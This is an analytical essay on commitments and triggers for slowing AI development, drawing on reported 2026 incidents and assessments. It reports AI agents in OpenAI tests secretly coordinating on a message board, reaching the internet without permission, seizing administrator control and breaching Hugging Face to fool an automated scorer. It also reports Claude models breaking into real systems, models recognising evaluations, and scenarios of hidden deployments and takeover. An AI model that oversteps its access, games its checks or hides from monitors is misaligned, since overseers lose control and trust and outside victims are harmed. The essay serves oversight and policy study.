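Real findings are seldom either fully independent or copies of one another. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in four incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

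The four incidents provide little more than one piece of evidence about the test setup. They provide more evidence about the models, because a misconfiguration gives a model the opportunity to break into a real system but does not determine how the model uses it. But the models came from one company with similar training methods, and the instructions misled all of them in the same way. An assessor could reasonably count the incidents as one piece of evidence or as three, and the table above shows how much difference that can make.

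Anthropic initially took a position near one end of this range. In a letter to Congress, it called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

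After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is substantial reassurance about break-ins, though it depends on one Claude model detecting misconduct by another. It is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no trace of internet use, such as Astra's.

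Clean results pose a similar problem when models can recognise tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. A misaligned model could pass fifty tests because it recognised each one as a test, and the fifty passes would then be little better evidence of alignment than a single pass.

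### An outside verdict on four companies

An assessor with enough access can at least find out which findings overlap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which they reason before answering). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

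METR condensed this material, along with its own tests and the public literature, into six key facts, grouped under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could get past the safeguards. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for a highly robust one.

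The three-part structure makes the argument easier to follow, since a critic can attack one part at a time and a developer can see which part to work on. However, the probability of all three parts together still depends on how related they are. If means, motive and opportunity each had a probability of 50 percent (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent if they were independent and 50 percent if they always occurred together. They are probably somewhat related, because a more capable agent has more means and is also better at finding gaps in monitoring.

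This verdict would have been a weak basis for holding any company to a promise. "Plausibly" is too imprecise to serve as a threshold in a clause, and METR published its conclusion for the industry as a whole. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, each of which received its own private report. A company's board could have acted on that report, but the public could not tell which developer had come closest to the threshold.

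METR disclosed the other limits. Participants could leave without public notice until they had approved the use of their non-public information. They could have such information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting removals to protect its working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment.

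METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. The most serious weakness in using such an assessment as a trigger seems to be that a company could leave without the public ever learning that it had taken part. A company with bad results would have the strongest reason to do so.

### From "very low" to "low"

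Anthropic publishes a verdict of its own every few months. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the reasoning in unusual detail. It divides naturally arising misalignment along the eight harmful pathways it covers, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's systems, into three kinds. For each kind, the risk is the product of three quantities:

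> risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The company then defends a verbal estimate for most of these quantities:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive: it affects a broad range of inputs | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
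| Unknown and context-dependent: it appears only in narrow conditions | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this table depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If they could secretly plan and act without leaving evidence, the absence of evidence would mean little. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would then fail too. He thinks the claim probably holds for now, but points out that its support comes largely from evaluations, which a model with covert capabilities might be able to recognise. He also asks why Anthropic should be confident that it would notice such capabilities, given that it overlooked real break-ins until OpenAI's troubles led it to look.

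Outsiders would struggle to check the verdict even with perfect access, because Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of a computation inside the model. Even a computation that nobody can observe counts as misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. This makes the assessment broader than any list of events could be, but current tools cannot fully reveal such computations.

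#### Why the rating moved

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. In thezvi's account, the claims taken together supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had grown. The two accounts are compatible if the incidents made the company less sure of its estimates without changing them much. But thezvi also observes that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", which would on its own prevent an overall rating of "very low". The reasons for the change are therefore public, but how much each contributed is not.

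In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

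Two parties can agree on a risk rating and still disagree about whether a trigger has been met. METR later reviewed the same report's treatment of a different danger, the automation of AI research, with far more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic would therefore have agreed that no action was required if the commitment had depended on the rating, but might have disagreed if it had depended on the threshold.

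#### What the change obliged Anthropic to do

The new rating does not seem to have obliged Anthropic to restrict anything. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. It did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. That is weak evidence of a response to the rating, because thezvi suggests several other reasons for the decision, including that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work.

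Anthropic's safety policy had also loosened. In a list of criticisms, Calvin says that version 3 dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He thinks the most important parts are the regular risk reports, a published roadmap, and points at which executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company can veto big advances in capability. On this reading, Anthropic must explain itself if a rating worsens, but its leaders decide what else to do.

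A trigger based on overall judgment may still be worth something. thezvi expects leading companies to ignore or rewrite a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. He regrets the former, because a commitment is meant to bind a company that has talked itself into an exception. If he is right about both, the companies' overall judgment already decides what happens, regardless of their written triggers.

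### Totals that outsiders can recompute

A verbal rating is hard to dispute in detail because nobody can see how the assessor weighted the evidence. An assessor can fix this by publishing the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), quoted earlier on vague risk tolerances, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the policy and reasons for the score. Totals ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

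They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |
| Overall | 51% | 18% |

In this table, 54 percent is the ceiling for risk treatment alone, and 51 percent is the overall figure. A reader who sees the two separately could mistake the difference for a change in the score between versions.

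The weights also matter a good deal. The overall ceiling is the plain average of the four areas. It would fall to 46 percent if risk analysis counted double and rise to 56 percent if governance did, with no change in any company's policy. Whether a trigger set at "below 50 percent" was met would therefore depend on the choice of weights. Publishing the figure for each area lets a critic show exactly where the verdict would change, though it doesn't settle which weights are right.

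Comparisons over time are harder because companies also rewrite the policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. The scores measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do.

#### Counting incidents from outside

Outsiders can also track AI behaviour by counting reported incidents. In *Scheming in the wild* (April 2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs looked for reports of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected posts from X that contained screenshots or shared links of conversations with AI systems. They then screened the posts, scored the evidence out of nine, removed duplicates, and counted incidents that scored at least five. From more than 183,000 transcripts,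 they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved only related behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction, and none was catastrophic.

The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. More reporting could explain some of this, so the researchers compared it with the number of posts discussing scheming, which rose only 1.7-fold. If the number of these posts is a fair measure of attention, increased attention leaves a factor of about 2.9 (4.9/1.7) unexplained.

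AI use could also have grown, as well as attention. The number of reported incidents is roughly the amount of AI use, times the rate of misbehaviour per use, times the share of cases that users notice and post. The remaining factor of 2.9 combines changes in the first two. For illustration, if use had doubled over the six months, the rate of misbehaviour per use would have risen by about 44 percent, and if use had tripled, the rate would have fallen slightly. People may also have moved from chatbots to coding agents, which have more chances to delete files or get around a restriction. And people who have seen other users' screenshots may be more likely to post their own, an effect that a count of general discussion would only partly capture.

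The trend therefore probably reflects more than publicity, but it does not show that models became more inclined to scheme. For a trigger concerned with total harm, the number of incidents matters even if it rose only because people used the models more. But judging whether a particular model is misaligned requires the rate of incidents per use, and the companies hold most of the usage data.

The main strength of such a count is its legibility. It needs no cooperation from any developer, and other researchers could repeat it. The researchers consider shared conversation links impossible to fake, though screenshots can be faked. Its sensitivity is much more limited. Like the Loss of Control Observatory's figures, it misses whatever users do not notice, and users never see the agents inside AI companies that METR was worried about. A rising count could justify an investigation, but a flat one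 would be weak evidence about the most dangerous cases.

### Slowing down without an incident

Even a very sensitive aggregate trigger is of little use unless developers will act without an incident, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the general reason that AI is advancing quickly through a dangerous stretch, and developers need to go slowly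 enough to get through it safely.

The example shows that a developer can act on an overall judgment. But Anthropic had not tied the delay to any published condition, so the example is not evidence that a developer will do so when an outsider invokes a promise. The summer's incidents, which Anthropic had cited in August when it raised its risk rating, may also have contributed by shaping the company's view of its own readiness, even if none of them prompted the delay.

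Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The best evidence of the delay is the company's filing to go public, in which Anthropic told investors in October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that something was delayed. He adds that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two models on 9 November.

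Opinions differ on how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches contrasts it with the four months, from February to June, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model. By Amodei's account, that earlier wait probably used up a significant part of the company's lead of several months. A trigger is supposed to provide time before harm occurs, and a six-week delay at one company may provide little if its rivals carry on at full speed.

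Amodei's essay also contains something close to an aggregate trigger. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The condition is the company's own belief, with no stated level of risk, list of evidence or outside judge. A critic could accuse Anthropic of misreading the evidence, but would struggle to prove that it had broken the promise.

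## Early warnings and the response in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but training and testing continued. Within days of discovering the break-in, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and paused other work. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that developers act on clear events but not on fainter signs, partly because some of the early signs were also clear events.

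### The signals before the breach

Most of what outsiders know about May and June comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. That spring the company was training several research models it never meant to release. Many of the training tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. Some were accidentally impossible because they depended on a file the agent could not reach.

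On 12 May an agent stuck on such a task left a note asking whether any other agent had the file. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, turning a shared internal service into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around then an internal team noticed an agent using the board, as well as some of the unauthorized internet access.

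On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion post to the technical report, says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders handling the outage. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

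| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | No known response | 60 |
| About 26 May | A team sees the messages and the internet access | Let the work continue | 46 |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the agents | Let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control a shared service | Rebuilt the service and restarted tests two days later | 6 |

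The last column shows how much lead time a trigger based on each signal would have given before the breach began on 11 July. OpenAI lost about 46 days by not acting on the team's May observation, and 14 days by not acting on the June alert.

The value of those days depends on how OpenAI would have used them. The July rebuild kept agents off the internet for about a day after the tests restarted. A longer stop in May might have achieved much more, because the research model that later led the attack was trained while the first message board was running. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced this model. Some of the agents' cheating had also earned rewards, which would have reinforced the behaviour.

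### The breach and the week after it

Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 servers and fully controlled at least one. The research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The scale of the incident became clear only when outsiders read the transcripts. In their report for METR and Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in those tests, but OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone.

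Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It connected them to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. The first finding given by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

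A promise to stop after a break-in would have been triggered on 11 July, but OpenAI would not have known for another nine days. During that time, agents attacked the company's own research systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster.

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published the same day, it wrote "should have" and listed weak escalation among the causes. "Should have" goes further because it implies that staff already had enough evidence to act.

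No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of who saw what in May. OpenAI set the period for the independent investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually every transcript that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The incidents in training were out of scope, as was OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI has the most reason to soften the account, though it is unflattering enough to be credible. A board or regulator that wanted to know why nobody stopped the run would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

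### Events that nobody put together

On a strict reading, agents met the invented clause about unauthorised access to an outside system on 26 May, 46 days before the July breach. In a separate research workload, they used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the breach. The internal team made its observation on about the same day, so in this case a crude incident trigger would have offered as much lead time as a subtle reading of weak signals, provided that somebody had noticed the event and reported it.

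The June alert was more ambiguous, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce hacking. If a misaligned model would set off such an alert in 60 percent of these tests and a well-aligned one in 40 percent, the alert has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Messages between agents that should be isolated are much stranger. If a misaligned model would produce them in 20 percent of runs and a well-aligned one in 2 percent, the ratio is 10. The alert alone would raise a 5 percent prior probability of misalignment to about 7 percent, and the messages alone would raise it to about 34 percent. Together they would raise it to 44 percent if they were independent, which they were not entirely.

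These numbers are invented, but they show which piece of evidence mattered most. The on-call staff on 27 June had both pieces and let the run continue. The leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not have the stronger piece, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. An aggregate trigger would have needed someone whose job was to collect this evidence, and OpenAI seems to have had no such person.

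The case also shows that a drafter has to specify whose knowledge triggers a commitment. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. More precisely, some of its employees knew. A clause that takes effect when any employee sees the evidence would have given OpenAI 46 days of lead time, while one that takes effect only when senior leaders recognise it might have given none.

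The events of 5 July are the hardest to fit into a contrast between clear incidents and faint signals. Agents had taken control of an internal service, and responders discovered this within a day of the outage. The incident was serious and concrete, but OpenAI treated it as a security fault. It fixed the weakness, informed the software's developer and resumed testing two days later. The response to the Hugging Face breach was much stronger, which could be because that breach was worse or because its outside victim had already gone public. These explanations are hard to separate, but if the second is right, a concrete event may lead to little action when only the AI developer can see it.

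All these signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, because an incident timeline leaves out similar alerts that led nowhere. If the on-call staff handled 50 comparable alerts that quarter and only this one preceded a breach, stopping for each would have interrupted 49 runs unnecessarily. Hindsight also affects OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do less well on the next one. Their lead time would also have been much shorter than the 46 days that a human observation had already provided.

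### What OpenAI stopped, and why

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, though it later found one more version still running. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and models derived from it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. Immediately after the incident, the company had paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then cleared each workload separately. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI reported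 great cost and delays to its research, and introduced a new alert procedure.

The post attributes the slowdown to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out and that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On that account, the pause was partly a response to a capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) interpreted the pause the same way and called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

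OpenAI shut down the research model about two weeks before the Astra announcement, so the incident almost certainly caused the shutdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said by late July that the company paused training after the breach, which he called the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that he did not specify whether the pause covered one model or all of them. It also argues that a company would hardly invent an incident for publicity if it then had to stop training.

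The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run are harder to attribute. OpenAI may have had early results on Astra well before 7 August. Altman later said a further reason was that the company's unreleased models were misaligned to varying degrees. That judgment covers several models, and the incident was at most part of the evidence for it.

#### A threshold that the breach may have crossed

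OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. In July, the agents did something very close to this, though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts drew that conclusion within days. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra meets the Critical threshold, it called Astra the first model to receive the designation.

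Two arguments support leaving the research model unrated. Hundreds of agents with unusually large reasoning budgets carried out the attack together, which is different from one model succeeding at a set task. OpenAI had also restricted access to the model, so a rating would have changed little. Still, although the written threshold was fairly specific, OpenAI was free to decide when to apply it and to which model.

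#### From a cyber incident to a warning shot

OpenAI (2026) published the first announcement on 21 July under the heading "Security" and described an "unprecedented cyber incident". The announcement mentioned alignment only briefly, as one of several things to strengthen, and said that the models had been after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

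OpenAI shut down the research model because of its conduct, before it had worked out what the agents were trying to do. By 26 August, a month later, it was describing the behaviour as misaligned and calling the incident a "warning shot". If OpenAI had made a promise that depended on a finding of misalignment, it could have spent most of that month arguing that the promise did not yet apply.

### Calls to slow the industry

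By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories.

Politicians reacted more slowly. When Altman visited Congress after the letter appeared, the breach hardly came up, according to reporters' notes collected in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Altman said he would not use the word "deceleration", though he supported pacing AI as models become more capable. The ten House members who cited the breach in their letter did so only in mid-September.

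That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable, similarly misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

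Amodei also argued that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Incident triggers normally bind only the company whose model misbehaved, so this would be a large change. If one company's incident counted for all of them, no company would gain a commercial advantage from a rival's bad luck. Companies would also have more reason to watch one another and to dispute what happened at other laboratories.

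Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would take in embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

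The heads of rival companies mostly agreed. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI as well. The parts of the plan that needed only a company's consent moved forward within weeks, but those that needed governments met opposition. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

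### The response to METR's warning in May

METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, 53 days before the breach and a week after the first message on OpenAI's board. The report warned that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. OpenAI's agents were already organising without their developers' knowledge, but METR could not have seen this because its assessment covered only mid-February to mid-March.

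The public response was much quieter than the one in July. In its progress report for March to June, METR described its findings without mentioning a pause or policy change by any of the four companies. This is weak evidence that there was none, because METR had no particular reason to list the companies' decisions in a report on its own work, and a company may have acted on its private report without announcing it.

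METR had not asked anyone to pause either, but it did recommend that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from AI used inside companies. That recommendation is a fairer basis for comparison, because the two largest developers promised something similar, and in some ways stronger, about four months later. Amodei cited the incident as a reason for his plan, so it probably contributed. But he also cited faster progress in AI, and METR's pilot may have made outside access look workable.

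There had been other warnings. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) recalled METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure the model's abilities. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of Mythos broke out of a sealed environment when told to try. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, treats the breach as predictable. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about it was new and asks why this moment had such an effect.

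The breach had a named victim, which is probably part of the answer. Hugging Face had its own records and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter internal. METR's finding concerned four companies, had no victim, and required the reader to accept a chain of reasoning about what agents might do.

Even after the breach, few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications, according to Platformer. The economist Tyler Cowen apparently found the limited damage reassuring, and Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody should judge a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. Both sides accepted that the breach had happened and disagreed only about how much danger it revealed.

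### A last clear warning, or ordinary negligence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the incident might be the last warning of its kind. The closing section of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". Cotra had expected to find a few agents that escaped separately. She wrote that what she found felt more than halfway from the typical cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside such a company.

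Cotra's argument depends on whom the agents were trying to deceive. They put great effort into fooling an automated scorer and little into fooling people. OpenAI likewise found that the agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their private reasoning, and saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Later agents that did try to deceive human investigators could leave much less evidence, and a company could also cover up what it found. If she is right, incident triggers will become less sensitive as models improve, and a clause that would have worked in 2026 may fail a year later.

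Others see the incident as a badly run test. *We have been warned* cites security experts who attributed the breach to "human failure" and an inadequate test environment. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Andrew Chipman, a director at the security company ProCircular, who thought OpenAI had taken no basic measures to isolate the model and should have physically separated the test environment from the internet.

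OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. The company already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It also gave agents long periods to work on problems that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wording encouraged their behaviour. In OpenAI's defence, the agents got out partly through previously unknown software flaws.

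*We have been warned* also observed that no other company's models had gone wrong so badly despite similar abilities, which would suggest that OpenAI in particular was careless. Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta later weakened that argument somewhat, although Amodei describes the incidents outside OpenAI as less severe.

Cotra and the security experts disagree more about future incidents than about the one in July. If the experts are right that negligence was the main problem, better isolation and monitoring should make future breaches rarer and easier to catch. If Cotra is right, models may learn to hide from monitors faster than developers can improve the monitoring. One incident cannot settle this, because these agents made little effort to hide from people.

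The negligence explanation gives no more reason to rely on a developer's promise. OpenAI's failures included mishandling warnings that its employees had seen and partly understood. A commitment that depended on the same employees to recognise a trigger and report it to someone with the authority to stop the run could have failed in the same way.

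## Misses, false alarms and what each costs

Even if employees report every warning they see, a trigger can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm over a safe one. Clauses that catch more dangerous models usually stop more safe ones too. Choosing a clause therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and on whether the developer acts when a model meets the trigger.

### A rule for when to stop

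Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous before some new evidence arrives, M the cost of a miss, and F the cost of a false alarm. The developer should stop if the likelihood ratio (LR) of the evidence is high enough:

> LR > (F / M) × (1 − p) / p

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from continuing and stopping. Let q be the developer's probability of danger after seeing the evidence. The expected loss is qM from continuing and (1 − q)F from stopping, so stopping has the lower expected loss when the odds of danger, q/(1 − q), exceed F/M. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal LR × p/(1 − p), and rearranging the inequality gives the rule.

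Suppose p is 10 percent and a model tampers with a monitor, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 in the earlier invented example. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, stopping requires a ratio above 4.5, so the developer should continue. If a miss is three times as bad, stopping requires only a ratio above 3, so the developer should stop. Two people who agree on every fact about the model can therefore disagree about stopping it because they weigh the two errors differently.

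Meteorologists use an equivalent rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Each time the villagers run to help, six of them lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $600 in total. They should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 percent. (F is $60 here and M is $540, since responding costs $60 whether or not there is a wolf.) The boy could be right to raise the alarm even if nine warnings in ten were false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

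The rule depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the model is either dangerous or safe, that the developer either stops or continues, and that stopping in time prevents all of the harm. It also assumes that the developer knows p and the likelihood ratio, and cares only about average cost. Finally, it assumes that today's decision does not change how anyone reacts to the next warning. Most researchers who study false alarms question this last assumption.

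### The two triggers compared

Suppose that developers build 1,000 models and 100 of them are dangerous, so p is still 10 percent. An incident trigger catches 30 percent of the dangerous models and falsely flags 1 percent of the safe ones. An aggregate trigger catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and falsely flags 15 percent of the safe ones. These figures are invented.

| Out of 1,000 models | Incident trigger | Aggregate trigger |
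|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 30 | 80 |
| Dangerous models missed | 70 | 20 |
| Safe models stopped | 9 | 135 |
| Chance of danger if a model meets the trigger | 77% | 37% |
| Chance of danger if a model does not meet it | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The aggregate trigger catches 50 more dangerous models and stops 126 more safe ones. It is better if 50M is greater than 126F, that is, if M exceeds about 2.5F. Anyone who thinks a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe will put M far above that, so the aggregate trigger is much better if developers always keep their promises.

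Now suppose that developers act on 90 percent of the incident triggers that are met but only 40 percent of the aggregate triggers that are met, because an overall judgment is easier to dispute. They then stop 27 dangerous models and about 8 safe ones under the incident trigger, and 32 dangerous models and 54 safe ones under the aggregate trigger. The aggregate trigger's advantage shrinks to 5 dangerous models, and it stops about 46 more safe ones, so it is better only if M exceeds about 9.2F. If developers acted on only 34 percent of met aggregate triggers, they would stop the same number of dangerous models under either trigger.

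This calculation assumes that developers ignore true and false warnings equally often. Suppose they still act on 40 percent of met aggregate triggers, or 86 out of 215, but investigate well enough to act on 60 percent of the true ones. They then stop 48 dangerous models and 38 safe ones, and the aggregate trigger is better if M exceeds about 1.4F. If they instead act on only 30 percent of the true ones, perhaps because the most dangerous models are also the most profitable, they stop 24 dangerous models and 62 safe ones, and the incident trigger is better on both counts. An outsider who knew only the overall response rate couldn't tell these cases apart.

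### Numbers that nobody has

The comparison depends heavily on p, the share of models that are dangerous. The next table varies p and keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Incident trigger is right | Aggregate trigger is right | Aggregate is better if M exceeds (full response) | Aggregate is better if M exceeds (90% and 40% response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
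| 1% | 23% | 5% | 28F | 101F |
| 10% | 77% | 37% | 2.5F | 9.2F |
| 30% | 93% | 70% | 0.65F | 2.4F |

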